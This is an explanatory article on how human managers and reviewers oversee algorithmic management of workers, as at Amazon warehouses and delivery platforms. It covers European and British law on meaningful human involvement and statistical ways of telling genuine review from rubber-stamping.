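# How Human Supervisors Behave When They Oversee Algorithmic Management

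## What is algorithmic management, and who oversees it?

Algorithmic management is the use of software to direct, evaluate or discipline workers, tasks that human managers used to do. Lee and colleagues coined the term in 2015, in a study of ride-hailing drivers whose apps assigned them trips and tracked their ratings. Employers have since brought similar software into warehouses, shops, call centres, hotels and banks. Such a system usually has a human overseer, whose job includes checking, correcting or approving its decisions. Lawmakers, especially in Europe, increasingly rely on overseers to catch the software's mistakes.

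### From a scanner to a warning

Amazon's warehouses are a well-documented example. Workers who pick or stow goods scan each item, and the software logs the time between scans. It counts minutes without recorded activity as "time off task" but doesn't record the reason for them. United for Respect, a workers' campaign group, gives the example of a toilet trip with a two-minute walk each way and five minutes inside, which adds up to nine minutes of time off task.

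The minutes then go to a manager. Motherboard's *Internal Documents Show Amazon's Dystopian System for Tracking Workers Every Minute* draws on leaked company files, which include screenshots of the tool that tracks each worker's total. For every shift, the manager has to identify the "top offender", ask that worker for an explanation, and deduct any time lost to a genuine obstacle. At JFK8, Amazon's warehouse on Staten Island in New York, the guidelines set a first written warning at 30 to 59 minutes. A total in that range works as a flag, an automatic notice that a worker has or may have breached a target or rule.

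Amazon (2023) also supplied managers with wording for the warning. The manager starts from the day's total, subtracts 12 minutes for stand-up meetings and 17 minutes for each paid break, and writes down what the worker said in a "Seek to understand" conversation. Suppose the tool shows 90 minutes for a worker with two paid breaks. The deductions come to 46 minutes, which leaves 44, well inside the range for a written warning. The worker explains that a conveyor stood still for a quarter of an hour. If the manager believes this and takes off another 15 minutes, the total drops to 29 and the warning lapses. If not, the warning goes out. (The worker is invented, and the deductions and the threshold come from separate documents, but the steps are Amazon's.)

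So the outcome can depend on a short conversation and on whether one person believes another. Amazon did not intend every flag to lead to a penalty. Its guidelines described the aim as making workers aware of the audit, and the company said dismissals for time off task or missed productivity targets made up less than 1% of its terminations in 2019.

### Direction, evaluation, discipline

This episode includes three functions of management. *Algorithmic Management* (Wood, 2021), a review for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, takes them from earlier work by Kellogg, Valentine and Christin.

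Direction covers what workers do, in what order and how fast. In the Italian Amazon warehouse that Delfanti studied, goods sit on the shelves in no order a person could learn, so a picker depends on a handheld device to find the next item. The device also gives the route and the time allowed.

Evaluation means measuring the worker's performance. The same device records how many items the picker handles per hour, and the software compares this rate with a target derived from earlier rates. Wood found that evaluation was the closest of the three functions to running without human involvement, which affects everything an overseer does later. The manager in the example can dispute the 15 minutes, but someone decided long before that conversation whether gaps between scans are a fair measure of work.

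Discipline includes rewards as well as punishments, and it need not involve a reprimand. Foodora, a food-delivery platform, sorted its riders in Germany into three groups by score. The top group could book shifts on Monday, the next on Tuesday and the last on Wednesday, when the good shifts might be gone. At a British warehouse that Gent studied, workers got a text message in the morning that confirmed or cancelled their shift based on the previous day's productivity. Neither arrangement includes a "Seek to understand" conversation or an obvious moment for an overseer to step in.

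### How much each level of automation leaves to a person

Wood classifies management software by how much it leaves to human managers, adapting the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for self-driving vehicles. At the low end, the software assists managers, who continuously use their own judgement and can use or ignore its output. With partial automation, a function such as scheduling runs without human input unless a manager chooses to intervene. Wood reserves the term "algorithmic management" for systems that direct, evaluate and discipline workers all at once, and divides these into conditional, high and full automation.

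Under conditional automation, the system relies on managers to respond to requests at critical moments, though they may ignore or overrule it. Under high automation, the system continues whether or not anyone responds, but managers can still review and reverse a decision on their own initiative. Under full automation, nobody would be able to change a decision. Wood treated this last level as an ideal type that was far from being realised in 2021, partly because European and British law restricts consequential decisions made by a machine alone.

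The practical difference between conditional and high automation is what happens when the overseer does nothing, so an inattentive overseer does different damage under each. In the warehouse example, no warning goes out until a manager writes it, but on a platform that closes accounts automatically, an account stays closed until somebody reopens it.

Wood put logistics firms such as Amazon near conditional automation, and Uber, UberEATS, Deliveroo and Foodora near high automation. A later review, also titled *Algorithmic Management*, likewise classifies most known systems as conditional automation and ride-hailing as a rare case of high automation. These labels are too coarse for whole companies, though, and it seems better to apply them to particular decisions at particular sites. Wood also cites a 2019 press report that at least one American Amazon warehouse generated dismissals for low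 productivity without input from supervisors, although managers could intervene. *Automated Processing of Data on Work Performance and Employee Evaluation* reports that in Poland, the results of Amazon's weekly evaluation affect a worker's employment status without any input from supervisors.

### How widespread the systems are

The broadest figures for Europe come from AIM-WORK, a survey of 70,316 people in all EU member states that the Joint Research Centre ran in 2024 and 2025. The Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) reports that software allocates shifts or rosters to 24% of workers and tasks to 21%. Harsher practices are rarer. In AIM-WORK, 5% of workers said that a digital device set their pace, and 7% said that they could automatically lose shifts because of a low score. *The Algorithmic Workplace* (Social Europe, 2025),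 by researchers from the project, adds that 7% of workers are subject to both location tracking and algorithmic direction, a combination common in transport and logistics, while only 2% face every type of monitoring and algorithmic management.

*Algorithmic management in the workplace* (OECD, 2025), an employer survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries, reported far higher numbers. In the United States, 90% of managers said their firm used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The average was 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and the figure for Japan was 40%. The surveys differ mostly because they define adoption differently. The OECD counted a firm as an adopter if it used any of 15 kinds of tool, including software that only records working time. Across all six countries, 14% of managers reported tools that sanction poor performance,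 a narrower measure that is more useful for studying oversight.

People who do professional work remotely through online platforms are monitored much more closely. In a survey by two EU agencies, three-quarters of these workers reported constant time tracking, according to WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026).

Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) analysed the AIM-WORK answers and found that algorithmic management is associated with less autonomy, less freedom to take breaks and more stress. The associations are strongest where software regulates how and how fast people carry out tasks, and they vary a good deal between countries.

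None of these figures measures oversight. The AIM-WORK interviewers asked workers whether automatic systems sometimes do a manager's work "with little or no human input", but a worker who receives a roster on a phone is unlikely to know whether a manager looked at it first.

### Five kinds of overseer

The line manager on the floor is the overseer closest to the worker. In an Amazon warehouse this is typically an area manager, who is a middle manager. Delfanti found that managers in Italy could see each picker's rate and the times of breaks and toilet visits. They can also see the picker and the stopped conveyor, which no other overseer can. They may deduct minutes or drop a warning, but their targets are set above them, and they answer to the operations managers who want those targets met.

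Researchers disagree about how much is left for human managers to do. Briken and Taylor, who studied Amazon in Britain, wrote that management there "consists of executing decisions based on data analytics". Kellogg, Valentine and Christin see a larger role for people they call "algorithmic brokers", who explain a system's logic and value to others in the organisation, sometimes connecting the two sides and sometimes shielding one from the other. They had specialists in mind more than shift managers. In one of their examples, a police organisation with predictive software, intelligence officers were supposed to get patrols to follow the predictions but began to direct them by their own, largely subjective, readings. A line manager does some of the same work when telling a picker what a total means and what will count as an excuse, but also has the power to punish.

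Ivanova and colleagues found that dispatchers at the delivery platforms Deliveroo and Foodora in Germany watched riders and orders in real time and sorted out problems. The Foodora app told riders to contact a dispatcher when an order ran over its calculated time. Dispatchers can see deliveries across the city, but they can mostly change only the order at hand, and they act on behalf of the platform to get the food delivered. Hub managers have a related job at a fixed site, such as a dark store, a small warehouse closed to the public that packs groceries for delivery. Like line managers, they share a building with their workers, but they answer to a company whose orders come through an app. *Lost in Automation* (2025) draws on 51 interviews with middle managers and shop-floor workers in three Spanish dark stores.

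A remote reviewer never meets the worker. Gray and Suri described how Uber checked drivers' identities by comparing a new photograph with the one on file. When the software could not confirm a match, for example because a driver had shaved off his beard, it sent the pictures to people doing piecework online. Such a reviewer has two images, can answer yes or no, and is accountable to whoever pays for the task. Reviewers of fraud flags make more serious decisions, because their answers may lead to deactivation, the suspension or closure of a worker's account, which stops the worker from earning on that platform. When former drivers in Britain took Uber to court over automated dismissals, the company replied that people had manually reviewed the deactivations. When Wood wrote in 2021, Uber had not disclosed how those reviews worked, so outsiders could not tell whether the oversight was real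 or nominal, meaning that it existed on paper but could not change outcomes.

Appeals agents get a case after the platform has closed an account and the worker has complained. They may be able to reopen the account, though they too work for the platform. In the studies Wood reviewed, American drivers with low ratings had no right of appeal. They could ask Uber to look at the decision again or, in some cities, pay for a course to get the account back. Uber was accused of answering these requests with generic automated replies.

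Finally, a central team sets the parameters. In Foodora's ranking of riders, weekend shifts after eight in the evening counted for 30% of the score, weekly hours and missed shifts for 25% each, and three smaller items for the rest. Whoever chose those weights affected every rider at once, probably without looking at a single case. Such a team sees aggregates and answers to senior management. Its power is also limited because many ordinary employers rent their software. Jarrahi, Newlands and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic management in a work context*, note that a company that buys from an outside supplier can be unable to adjust the algorithm or even understand how it works.

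### What happens to the manager's job

Jarrahi and colleagues argue that algorithmic management gives management as a whole more knowledge of workers and more control over them, but weakens individual managers, who hand over decisions to the system. Where the handover is complete, human intervention shifts to the system's design. Some staff are trained in the new tools and gain standing. Others carry out decisions they once helped make, until the company, and perhaps the managers themselves, see them as an "appendage to the system", in Zuboff's phrase. Managers also lose skill, because people learn judgement by making decisions. In a study Jarrahi and colleagues cite, recruiters who used AI hiring software had too little control over its criteria and ended up simply accepting the good recommendations.

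Managers themselves are more positive. In the OECD survey, 60% said that the tools improved their decisions, and they cited greater autonomy as one of the reasons. This counts against the argument but does not refute it, because the survey covered every kind of tool, including time clocks, and recorded managers' impressions of their own performance. Jarrahi and colleagues, however, were building a theory from other people's studies and measured nothing themselves. The most common concern among managers in the OECD survey, raised by 28%, was that it was unclear who is accountable when a decision turns out wrong.

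### Contesting, passing through, departing

An overseer who sees a flag on the screen can respond in three ways. One is to contest the flag on its merits, as the manager who believes the story about the conveyor does. If this changes the decision, it is an override, meaning a departure from what the system decided or recommended.

The overseer can also pass the flag through, so that the system's result stands. Often this is rubber-stamping, which means approving the result without any examination that could have changed it. But an overseer may also approve a result after examining it. A manager who asks about the 44 minutes, checks the answer and finds no obstacle will issue the same warning as one who never asked.

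The third possibility is that managers depart from the system for reasons of their own. A manager may drop a warning to repay a favour, or because the busy season has started and the shift cannot spare a fast packer. *The Algorithm's Middlemen* (Miszczyński, Pieczka and Klimek, 2026) describes middle managers in Amazon's Polish warehouses who work under algorithmic oversight while quietly resisting it. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) reports a two-year study of, among other things, how Amazon workers react to their managers' interventions. Company data can't easily replace such fieldwork, because a count of overrides doesn't show why managers made them. A deduction for a broken conveyor and a deduction for a friend can both appear on the form as 15 minutes and a line of explanation.

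## What does the law require of human overseers?

Four laws contain most of the European rules on human oversight of management software. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general law on personal data, has applied since 2018. The EU adopted the Platform Work Directive and the AI Act in 2024, and Britain amended its own version of the GDPR through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. These laws deal with basic matters, such as whether a person has to take part in a decision. None of them distinguishes a manager who overrides the system because a conveyor broke from one who does it to help a friend.

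### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Dismissal clearly qualifies, and so does closing an account that someone depends on for income. The article applies to bank customers as well as warehouse pickers.

A company may fully automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention from its staff, state a point of view and contest the decision. Employers can rarely rely on consent, because regulators doubt that workers are free to refuse.

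Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a manager makes the decision with the software's help, the article does not apply, and the worker cannot use it to contest the decision. This gives employers a reason to add a person to the process, whether or not that person does anything useful.

Joint guidelines from the EU's data protection regulators, revised in 2018, state that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The overseer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A manager who routinely applies a score without any real influence on the result doesn't count as meaningful oversight. The regulators also expect companies to record how far people take part in a decision, and at what stage. A draft issued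 by the Dutch data protection authority in 2025 also calls for real authority to overrule the software and rules out rubber-stamping, according to *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026).

This guidance does not require overseers to disagree with the system. A manager who checks a flag properly and then issues the warning has done what the regulators want.

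The EU Court of Justice extended Article 22 in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. A bank had refused someone a loan after Schufa, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. The applicant asked how Schufa had calculated the score, but the agency cited trade secrets and gave only a general outline. It also argued that the bank had made the decision and that Schufa had merely prepared it. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. Under Schufa's argument, the Court reasoned, the applicant would lack legal protection, because the bank couldn't explain the score and the agency wouldn't have to.

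The judgment matters for employers that rent software to score workers. If managers nearly always act on the supplier's scores, the supplier may be making automated decisions even though a manager signs each one. But the Court did not say how heavily the decision-maker must rely on the score, and its case involved two separate companies. Where one company both calculates the score and acts on it, the guidelines on token involvement more directly support treating the decision as automated.

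The largest penalty under Article 22 concerns a simpler situation, in which no human intervened at all. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. The authority found that Uber's software had suspended drivers suspected of fraud and suspended or permanently deactivated drivers with low ratings. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions*, a notice from the French regulator, the Dutch authority based its decision on the complete absence of human intervention. In Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), the Dutch authority's deputy chair said that a human should have reviewed the decisions first.

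Uber has appealed. In a report carried by Euronext, it said that the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. Even if the fine stands, it will not settle how much human review is enough, because the authority found no review. In 2023, the Amsterdam court of appeal dealt with the harder case, in which Uber pointed to human reviewers.

### Articles 10 and 11 of the Platform Work Directive

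The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, usually called the Platform Work Directive, goes much further, but it covers only digital labour platforms. Article 10 requires a platform to oversee how the decisions of its automated systems affect the people who work through it, and to evaluate those effects with workers' representatives at least every two years.

An evaluation can reveal patterns that nobody would notice in a single case. If it finds a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed workers' rights, the platform must take steps to prevent such decisions in the future. It may have to change the system or stop using it. At Foodora, such an evaluation could have examined the choice to base 30% of a rider's score on weekend evening shifts. The platform sends the results to workers' representatives and, on request, to workers and authorities.

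The platform must have "sufficient human resources" for this work. Its overseers must have competence, training and authority, including the authority to override automated decisions. The directive also protects them from dismissal, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment for doing the job.

However, the protection for overseers is weaker than that for couriers in one respect. When couriers claim that a platform dismissed them for using their rights under the directive, and can show facts that suggest it, the platform generally has to prove that it had another reason. The directive does not extend this rule to overseers, so a reviewer who is dismissed after reopening too many accounts may have to prove that this was the reason, unless national law is more generous.

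Article 10(5) requires a human being to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, and any other decision that is equally detrimental to the worker. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this rule has no exceptions for contracts or consent. The directive's preamble defines restriction of an account as any limit on a person's ability to work through it, including limits on access to assignments, so the rule may apply to more than account closures. For example, Foodora made low-scoring riders wait until Wednesday to book their shifts. On a broad reading, a person would have to make that decision for each rider every week. A court might well reject that reading, since any ranking limits somebody's access to work.

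The requirements of competence, training and authority apply to people in charge of oversight and evaluation, while Article 10(5) mentions only "a human being", so a platform could argue that a clerk who confirms closures from a list is enough. That would defeat the purpose of the rule, and a court would probably read the two paragraphs together, but the text does not make this explicit.

Article 11 gives workers the right to an explanation of any decision that an automated decision-making system took or supported. The platform must name a contact person who will discuss the facts and the reasons with them. For the most serious decisions, such as closing an account or refusing payment, the platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then request a review, and the platform must send a precise written reply, with reasons, within two weeks.

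The article titled "Human review" doesn't specify who has to carry out the review, so the person who closed an account may also review the closure. The contact person needs enough authority to discuss and clarify the decision, but doesn't need the power to reverse it.

If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it, or pay compensation where correction is impossible. The platform must make the correction within two weeks of "the adoption of the decision". Read literally, this deadline can fall before the platform's reply to the worker is due. For example, if a platform closes an account on 1 March and the courier requests a review on 10 March, the platform has until 24 March to reply but must correct an unlawful closure by 15 March. National legislators may prefer to count the two weeks from the reply.

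Article 11 also excludes "business users" under an earlier EU regulation on online intermediaries, although most of the directive's rules on algorithmic management protect self-employed people as well as employees. Some self-employed platform workers may be business users, and they would have to rely on that regulation's weaker complaint procedures. Article 10(5) still applies to them, so a human has to close the account even if they have no right to a review under Article 11.

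Platforms remain responsible for these duties when an outside supplier runs the software, and member states must ensure that couriers who work through a subcontractor have the same protection as those with a direct contract. Data protection authorities enforce the rules on algorithmic management where they concern personal data, and can impose fines up to the GDPR's ceiling of €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

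### Which states have met the deadline

A directive obliges governments to pass national laws, and until they do, workers generally can't enforce it directly against a private company. The deadline for this one was 2 December 2026. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that all but four member states missed it. Haász (2026), using the same count, lists the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*.

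About ten other states had finished consulting unions and employers or had published work plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers an employment status. A state with such a law may still lack the oversight rules, because employment status is a separate part of the directive.

A count from the day before the deadline is slightly lower. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, list only Estonia, Italy and Slovakia. They add that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft law, and that France's labour minister had already said France would be late. Germany's Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, had called on the government to present a bill before the deadline, according to Bronowicka and Kocher (2026),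 in *Employees without Employers*.

*EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the European Commission urged governments on deadline day to act "swiftly, fully and effectively". The Commission can take governments that miss the deadline to the Court of Justice, which can fine them. Simet and Bacciarelli cite the €34 million Germany had to pay for its delay in implementing a directive on whistleblowers. For now, most of the EU's platform workers rely on Article 22 of the GDPR and any protections their national law adds.

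### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The AI Act applies to all employers whose software counts as AI. It classes several kinds of workplace system as high-risk, including those that decide on promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks based on a person's behaviour or traits, or monitor and evaluate performance. A supplier can avoid this classification by showing that its system doesn't materially influence decisions, unless the system profiles individuals, as most software that scores workers does.

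Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when they have evidence that contradicts it.

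Article 26 requires the deployer, usually the employer in this context, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Platform Work Directive has similar wording but also protects these people from reprisal. A warehouse manager who switches off a faulty evaluation tool would be using a power that Article 14 requires the provider to build in. If the company then punishes the manager for missing the shift's target, the AI Act offers no specific remedy.

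Workers can demand less under the AI Act than under the directive. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before putting a high-risk system into use. Under Article 86, a worker significantly harmed by a decision can demand an explanation of the system's role in it, but cannot demand that a person reconsider it. The Act generally requires two competent people to confirm a remote biometric identification match separately before anyone acts on it, but it does not require a second overseer for decisions about jobs.

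The oversight duties do not yet apply to employment systems. An amendment adopted in summer 2026 moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports and the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. According to the preamble of the amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the delay was due to late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. The amendment also softens a general duty to educate staff about AI. Companies must now take measures to support their employees' learning, but no longer have to ensure that employees know enough about AI. The separate training requirement for overseers in Article 26 remains.

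It is also unclear which systems the rules will cover. The Commission's guidelines on classifying high-risk systems were still a draft in July 2026, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. The high-risk rules don't apply to systems in use before the start date unless their design later changes significantly, so older warehouse software could remain exempt for years.

### Britain's test of meaningful human involvement

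The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 writes into British law roughly what EU regulators had already said in guidelines. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. A manager who confirms a score knowing nothing else about the worker therefore has a weaker claim to meaningful involvement than one who has talked to the worker.

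Failing the test has milder consequences in Britain than in the EU. Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits significant decisions that are solely automated, with some exceptions, while the British Act generally permits them if the company provides safeguards. The company must tell the person about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British employer whose human review turns out to be a formality will often owe its workers these safeguards, whereas an EU employer in the same position may have made an unlawful decision. Britain still strictly limits solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or trade union membership.

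The Act doesn't define "meaningful" any further. It lets ministers specify by regulation which kinds of involvement do or don't qualify, so they could tighten or loosen the test without a new Act of Parliament.

### Which duties reach a warehouse

The GDPR and its British counterpart apply to warehouses, as to any employer that processes personal data. The AI Act will apply if the software qualifies. The Platform Work Directive almost certainly does not apply. It defines a digital labour platform as a service that customers request electronically and that organises individuals' work as an essential part of what it does. Its preamble adds that the platform must play a significant role in matching demand with workers. An online shop that sends out goods from its own warehouse doesn't fit this definition. Dark stores, where pickers prepare grocery orders for couriers to collect, are a borderline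 case. The couriers are probably platform workers, but it is unclear from the text whether the pickers, who may work for the same company, are too.

The case of the manager with the 44 minutes shows how much these laws can leave uncovered. Suppose the warehouse is in the EU. The manager holds a conversation and decides whether to issue the warning, so the decision isn't solely automated. Even if the conversation were a formality, the company could argue that one written warning has no significant effect, although it may count towards a dismissal later. The AI Act might not apply either, because it covers systems that infer how to produce their output, not software that only executes rules written by people. Software that adds up the minutes between scans and compares the total with a fixed threshold seems to be excluded, while a model that predicts which workers will fall behind would probably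 be covered.

So the law may not guarantee this manager training, authority to drop the warning, or protection from reprisal. A person who reviews account closures for a delivery platform would have all three in a country that has implemented the directive. Article 22 applies more strongly where no manager takes part, as is reportedly the case with Amazon's weekly evaluation in Poland. National dismissal law, works councils and, in some American cities, local rules on deactivation can add duties.

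### What the texts leave open

None of the four laws sets a minimum time for a review. The Platform Work Directive gives a platform at most two weeks to reply, but the review itself can last seconds. If a reviewer handles 300 closures in an eight-hour shift, each gets 96 seconds. The regulators' guidelines support an indirect argument against this pace, because a reviewer who should consider all the relevant data has to read the trip records and the driver's messages, which is hard to do in that time. But an authority would have to make that argument case by case.

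The staffing requirements are just as vague. The requirement for "sufficient human resources" sets no ratio of overseers to workers or to decisions, and the AI Act's "necessary support" could range from a help page to a second reviewer. The texts also don't require a reviewer to speak to the worker before deciding. Under the directive, the platform can give its reasons on the day it closes the account, so the worker may first learn of the case after losing access to work.

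The laws also contain no explicit duty to record or publish how often overseers override the system. A worker who suspects rubber-stamping would need this information, along with how long reviewers spent on each case. The directive requires member states to let courts order platforms to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential material, but the worker first has to bring a case.

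## How can real oversight be told from rubber-stamping?

The simplest figure to ask for is the override rate, the share of a system's decisions that overseers change. By itself, it can't distinguish careful review from rubber-stamping. Suppose a delivery platform announces that its reviewers overturned 1% of account closures last year. Perhaps the software was right 99% of the time and the reviewers caught every mistake, or perhaps one closure in ten was wrong and the reviewers hardly looked.

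Overseers may also notice mistakes and leave them alone. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document, cites research on Polish job centres, where staff could correct an algorithm's profiles of their clients. Their handbook warned that the system recorded every change, and a trainer told them not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it". Staff rarely made corrections. Anyone who saw only the low number of corrections could have concluded that the software worked well.

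A high correction rate is just as ambiguous. Reviewers may be catching a bad system's errors, or they may be undoing good decisions out of favouritism or by mistake. Overseers sometimes introduce errors into output that was accurate or fair, according to the In-Mind article *Human oversight of AI*. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends reading correction rates alongside reviews of individual cases.

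An override rate of exactly zero is more informative. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about software review, argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. This argument requires someone to have measured the error rate, and it only works with enough cases. If 1% of flags are wrong, there is a 60% chance that a batch of 50 contains no wrong flags. In a batch of 1,000 that chance is close to zero, so a reviewer who has overturned nothing has almost certainly missed something.

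### Hits, false alarms and thresholds

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) describes what reviewers do more precisely, as a search for errors. It applies signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed to describe how people decide whether they have heard a faint tone. For an overseer, the "signal" is a mistake by the system.

A reviewer can overturn a flag or let it stand. Overturning a wrong flag is a hit, and letting it stand is a miss. Overturning a correct flag is a false alarm, a term used here only for the reviewer's mistake, not for a wrong flag. The hit rate is the share of wrong flags that the reviewer overturns, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct flags that the reviewer overturns.

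The theory assumes that every case leaves the reviewer with some impression of how strong the evidence against the flag is. Wrong flags tend to leave a stronger impression, but the evidence is noisy and the two groups overlap. On a graph they form two bell curves of equal width. The distance between the peaks, in standard deviations, is the reviewer's sensitivity, written d′:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

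The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is about −1.64. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 can't tell wrong flags from right ones. The reviewer's threshold, which is separate from d′, is how strong the impression has to be before the reviewer overturns the flag. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

Suppose software issues 1,000 flags, 100 of them wrong, and Ana and Ben each review every flag. Each overturns 50, an override rate of 5%. Ana overturns 45 of the wrong flags, a hit rate of 45%, and 5 of the 900 correct ones, a false-alarm rate of 0.56%. Converting these rates to z-scores gives her a d′ of −0.13 − (−2.54), or about 2.4. Ben picks his 50 at random, so on average he overturns 5% of each group (5 wrong flags and 45 correct ones), and his d′ is 0.

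Cleo, another supervisor in this example, is exactly as good as Ana at telling wrong flags from right ones but has a lower threshold, midway between the two curves. She overturns about 89 wrong flags and 102 right ones.

| Reviewer | Wrong flags overturned (of 100) | Right flags overturned (of 900) | Override rate | d′ | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 45 | 5 | 5% | 2.4 | 60 |
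| Ben | 5 | 45 | 5% | 0 | 140 |
| Cleo | 89 | 102 | 19% | 2.4 | 113 |

The software alone would make 100 wrong decisions. Ana reduces that number to 60, while Ben and Cleo both increase it. But only 11 of Cleo's wrong decisions are penalties that a worker didn't deserve, compared with 55 of Ana's. If an undeserved penalty is more than about 2.2 times as bad as dropping a deserved one, Cleo is a better reviewer than Ana. That seems plausible when a driver would lose an income over a low rating, and less so when the flag concerns dangerous driving.

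People's thresholds for suspecting bias can move a good deal while their sensitivity, or ability to tell biased decisions from fair ones, barely changes. In *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026) taught participants a rule for who deserved a pay rise, then asked them to pick out a company's suspicious decisions. Participants were readier to suspect discrimination when a decision did harm, such as refusing a pay rise. Harm mostly lowered their threshold and had only a small effect on their sensitivity. Similarly, a reviewer who overturns more account closures than warnings may simply be more cautious about closures.

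At the Polish job centres, fear of an inspection probably raised the advisers' thresholds, but it may not have made them worse at spotting a bad profile. If it didn't, training them to recognise errors would have done little good.

### What counts as success

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The EDPS (2025), which supervises data protection in EU institutions, warns that adding a person to a process doesn't by itself improve outcomes.

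*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) suggests two standards for judging whether oversight improves results. The person and the system together should do better than the system alone, or at least no worse than the person would do unaided. The researchers tested 48 physicians, including some final-year students, who classified heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. When the AI was right 90% of the time, physicians who saw its advice were right 81% of the time, so they fell short of the first standard. The researchers then made the AI less and less accurate. Physicians who saw its advice now did better than the AI but worse than physicians working without it, so they fell short of the second standard.

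Neither standard measures effort. A low d′ shows that the reviewer failed to separate good flags from bad, but it doesn't prove rubber-stamping, because the reviewer may have tried hard. Gaube and colleagues point out that overseers need to have the right information available, notice it and interpret it correctly. In the Dutch authority's example, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late after a dentist appointment. An overseer whose screen shows only clock times could study the case carefully and still miss the mistake, which would be obvious if the screen also showed the appointment.

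### What an outsider would need to see

Calculating a hit rate requires knowing which flags were wrong. One way to know is to plant misleading data or wrong outputs and check whether overseers catch them, which the Dutch authority calls mystery shopping. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends tracking the catch rate for planted faults over time and testing reviewers without the machine's help.

The test needs correct flags as well as wrong ones, because a reviewer who overturns everything would catch every planted error. It also needs many cases. If a reviewer catches 9 of 20 planted errors, the measured hit rate is 45%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 68%. A platform could pool a whole team's results, but that would hide a reviewer who never checks the flags.

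Planting errors suits remote reviewers, who can receive invented accounts without noticing. It works badly in a warehouse, where the manager knows the pickers and a planted flag could lead to an actual warning for one of them. There it would make more sense to reinvestigate a random sample of past flags, for instance by comparing a picker's explanation with the conveyor's maintenance log. The sample must include flags that managers let stand. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing agreements in this way, since an audit of overrides alone would miss the rubber-stamped cases.

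Reviewers who know that some cases are fake will probably look harder than usual, so the test may overstate how well they usually perform. The Dutch authority also warns that monitoring can make overseers less willing to question the algorithm openly, which would lower the hit rate being measured.

A harder problem is who decides what counts as wrong. *Using machine bias to measure human bias* (2024) notes that researchers can rarely score human decisions because they seldom have reliable correct answers to compare them with. A flag that counts 15 minutes against a picker is wrong by Amazon's own rules if the conveyor had stopped, but if the picker was in the toilet with a stomach illness, it may be accurate by those rules and still be unfair. Langer and colleagues accept that an auditor has to choose a standard of fairness before counting errors of this sort. If the employer chooses the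 standard, a reviewer can enforce a bad rule and still get a perfect score.

Ordinary records can fill some of the gaps, though most are better at exposing bad oversight than at proving good oversight. Time per case, for example, can show that a reviewer who approved an account closure in four seconds couldn't have read the driver's messages, but a file left open for ten minutes may only mean that the reviewer stepped away. The timing of the review also matters. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* reports that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, expects in its draft guidance that a person will review a decision before it is applied, while it can still be changed. A review that begins two hours after the account was closed does not meet that expectation.

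Records of contact with the worker show that someone asked for the worker's explanation. To see whether the answer affected the manager's decision, an auditor could compare workers who gave a checkable explanation with workers who gave none. If managers warned both groups equally often, the conversations were probably a formality.

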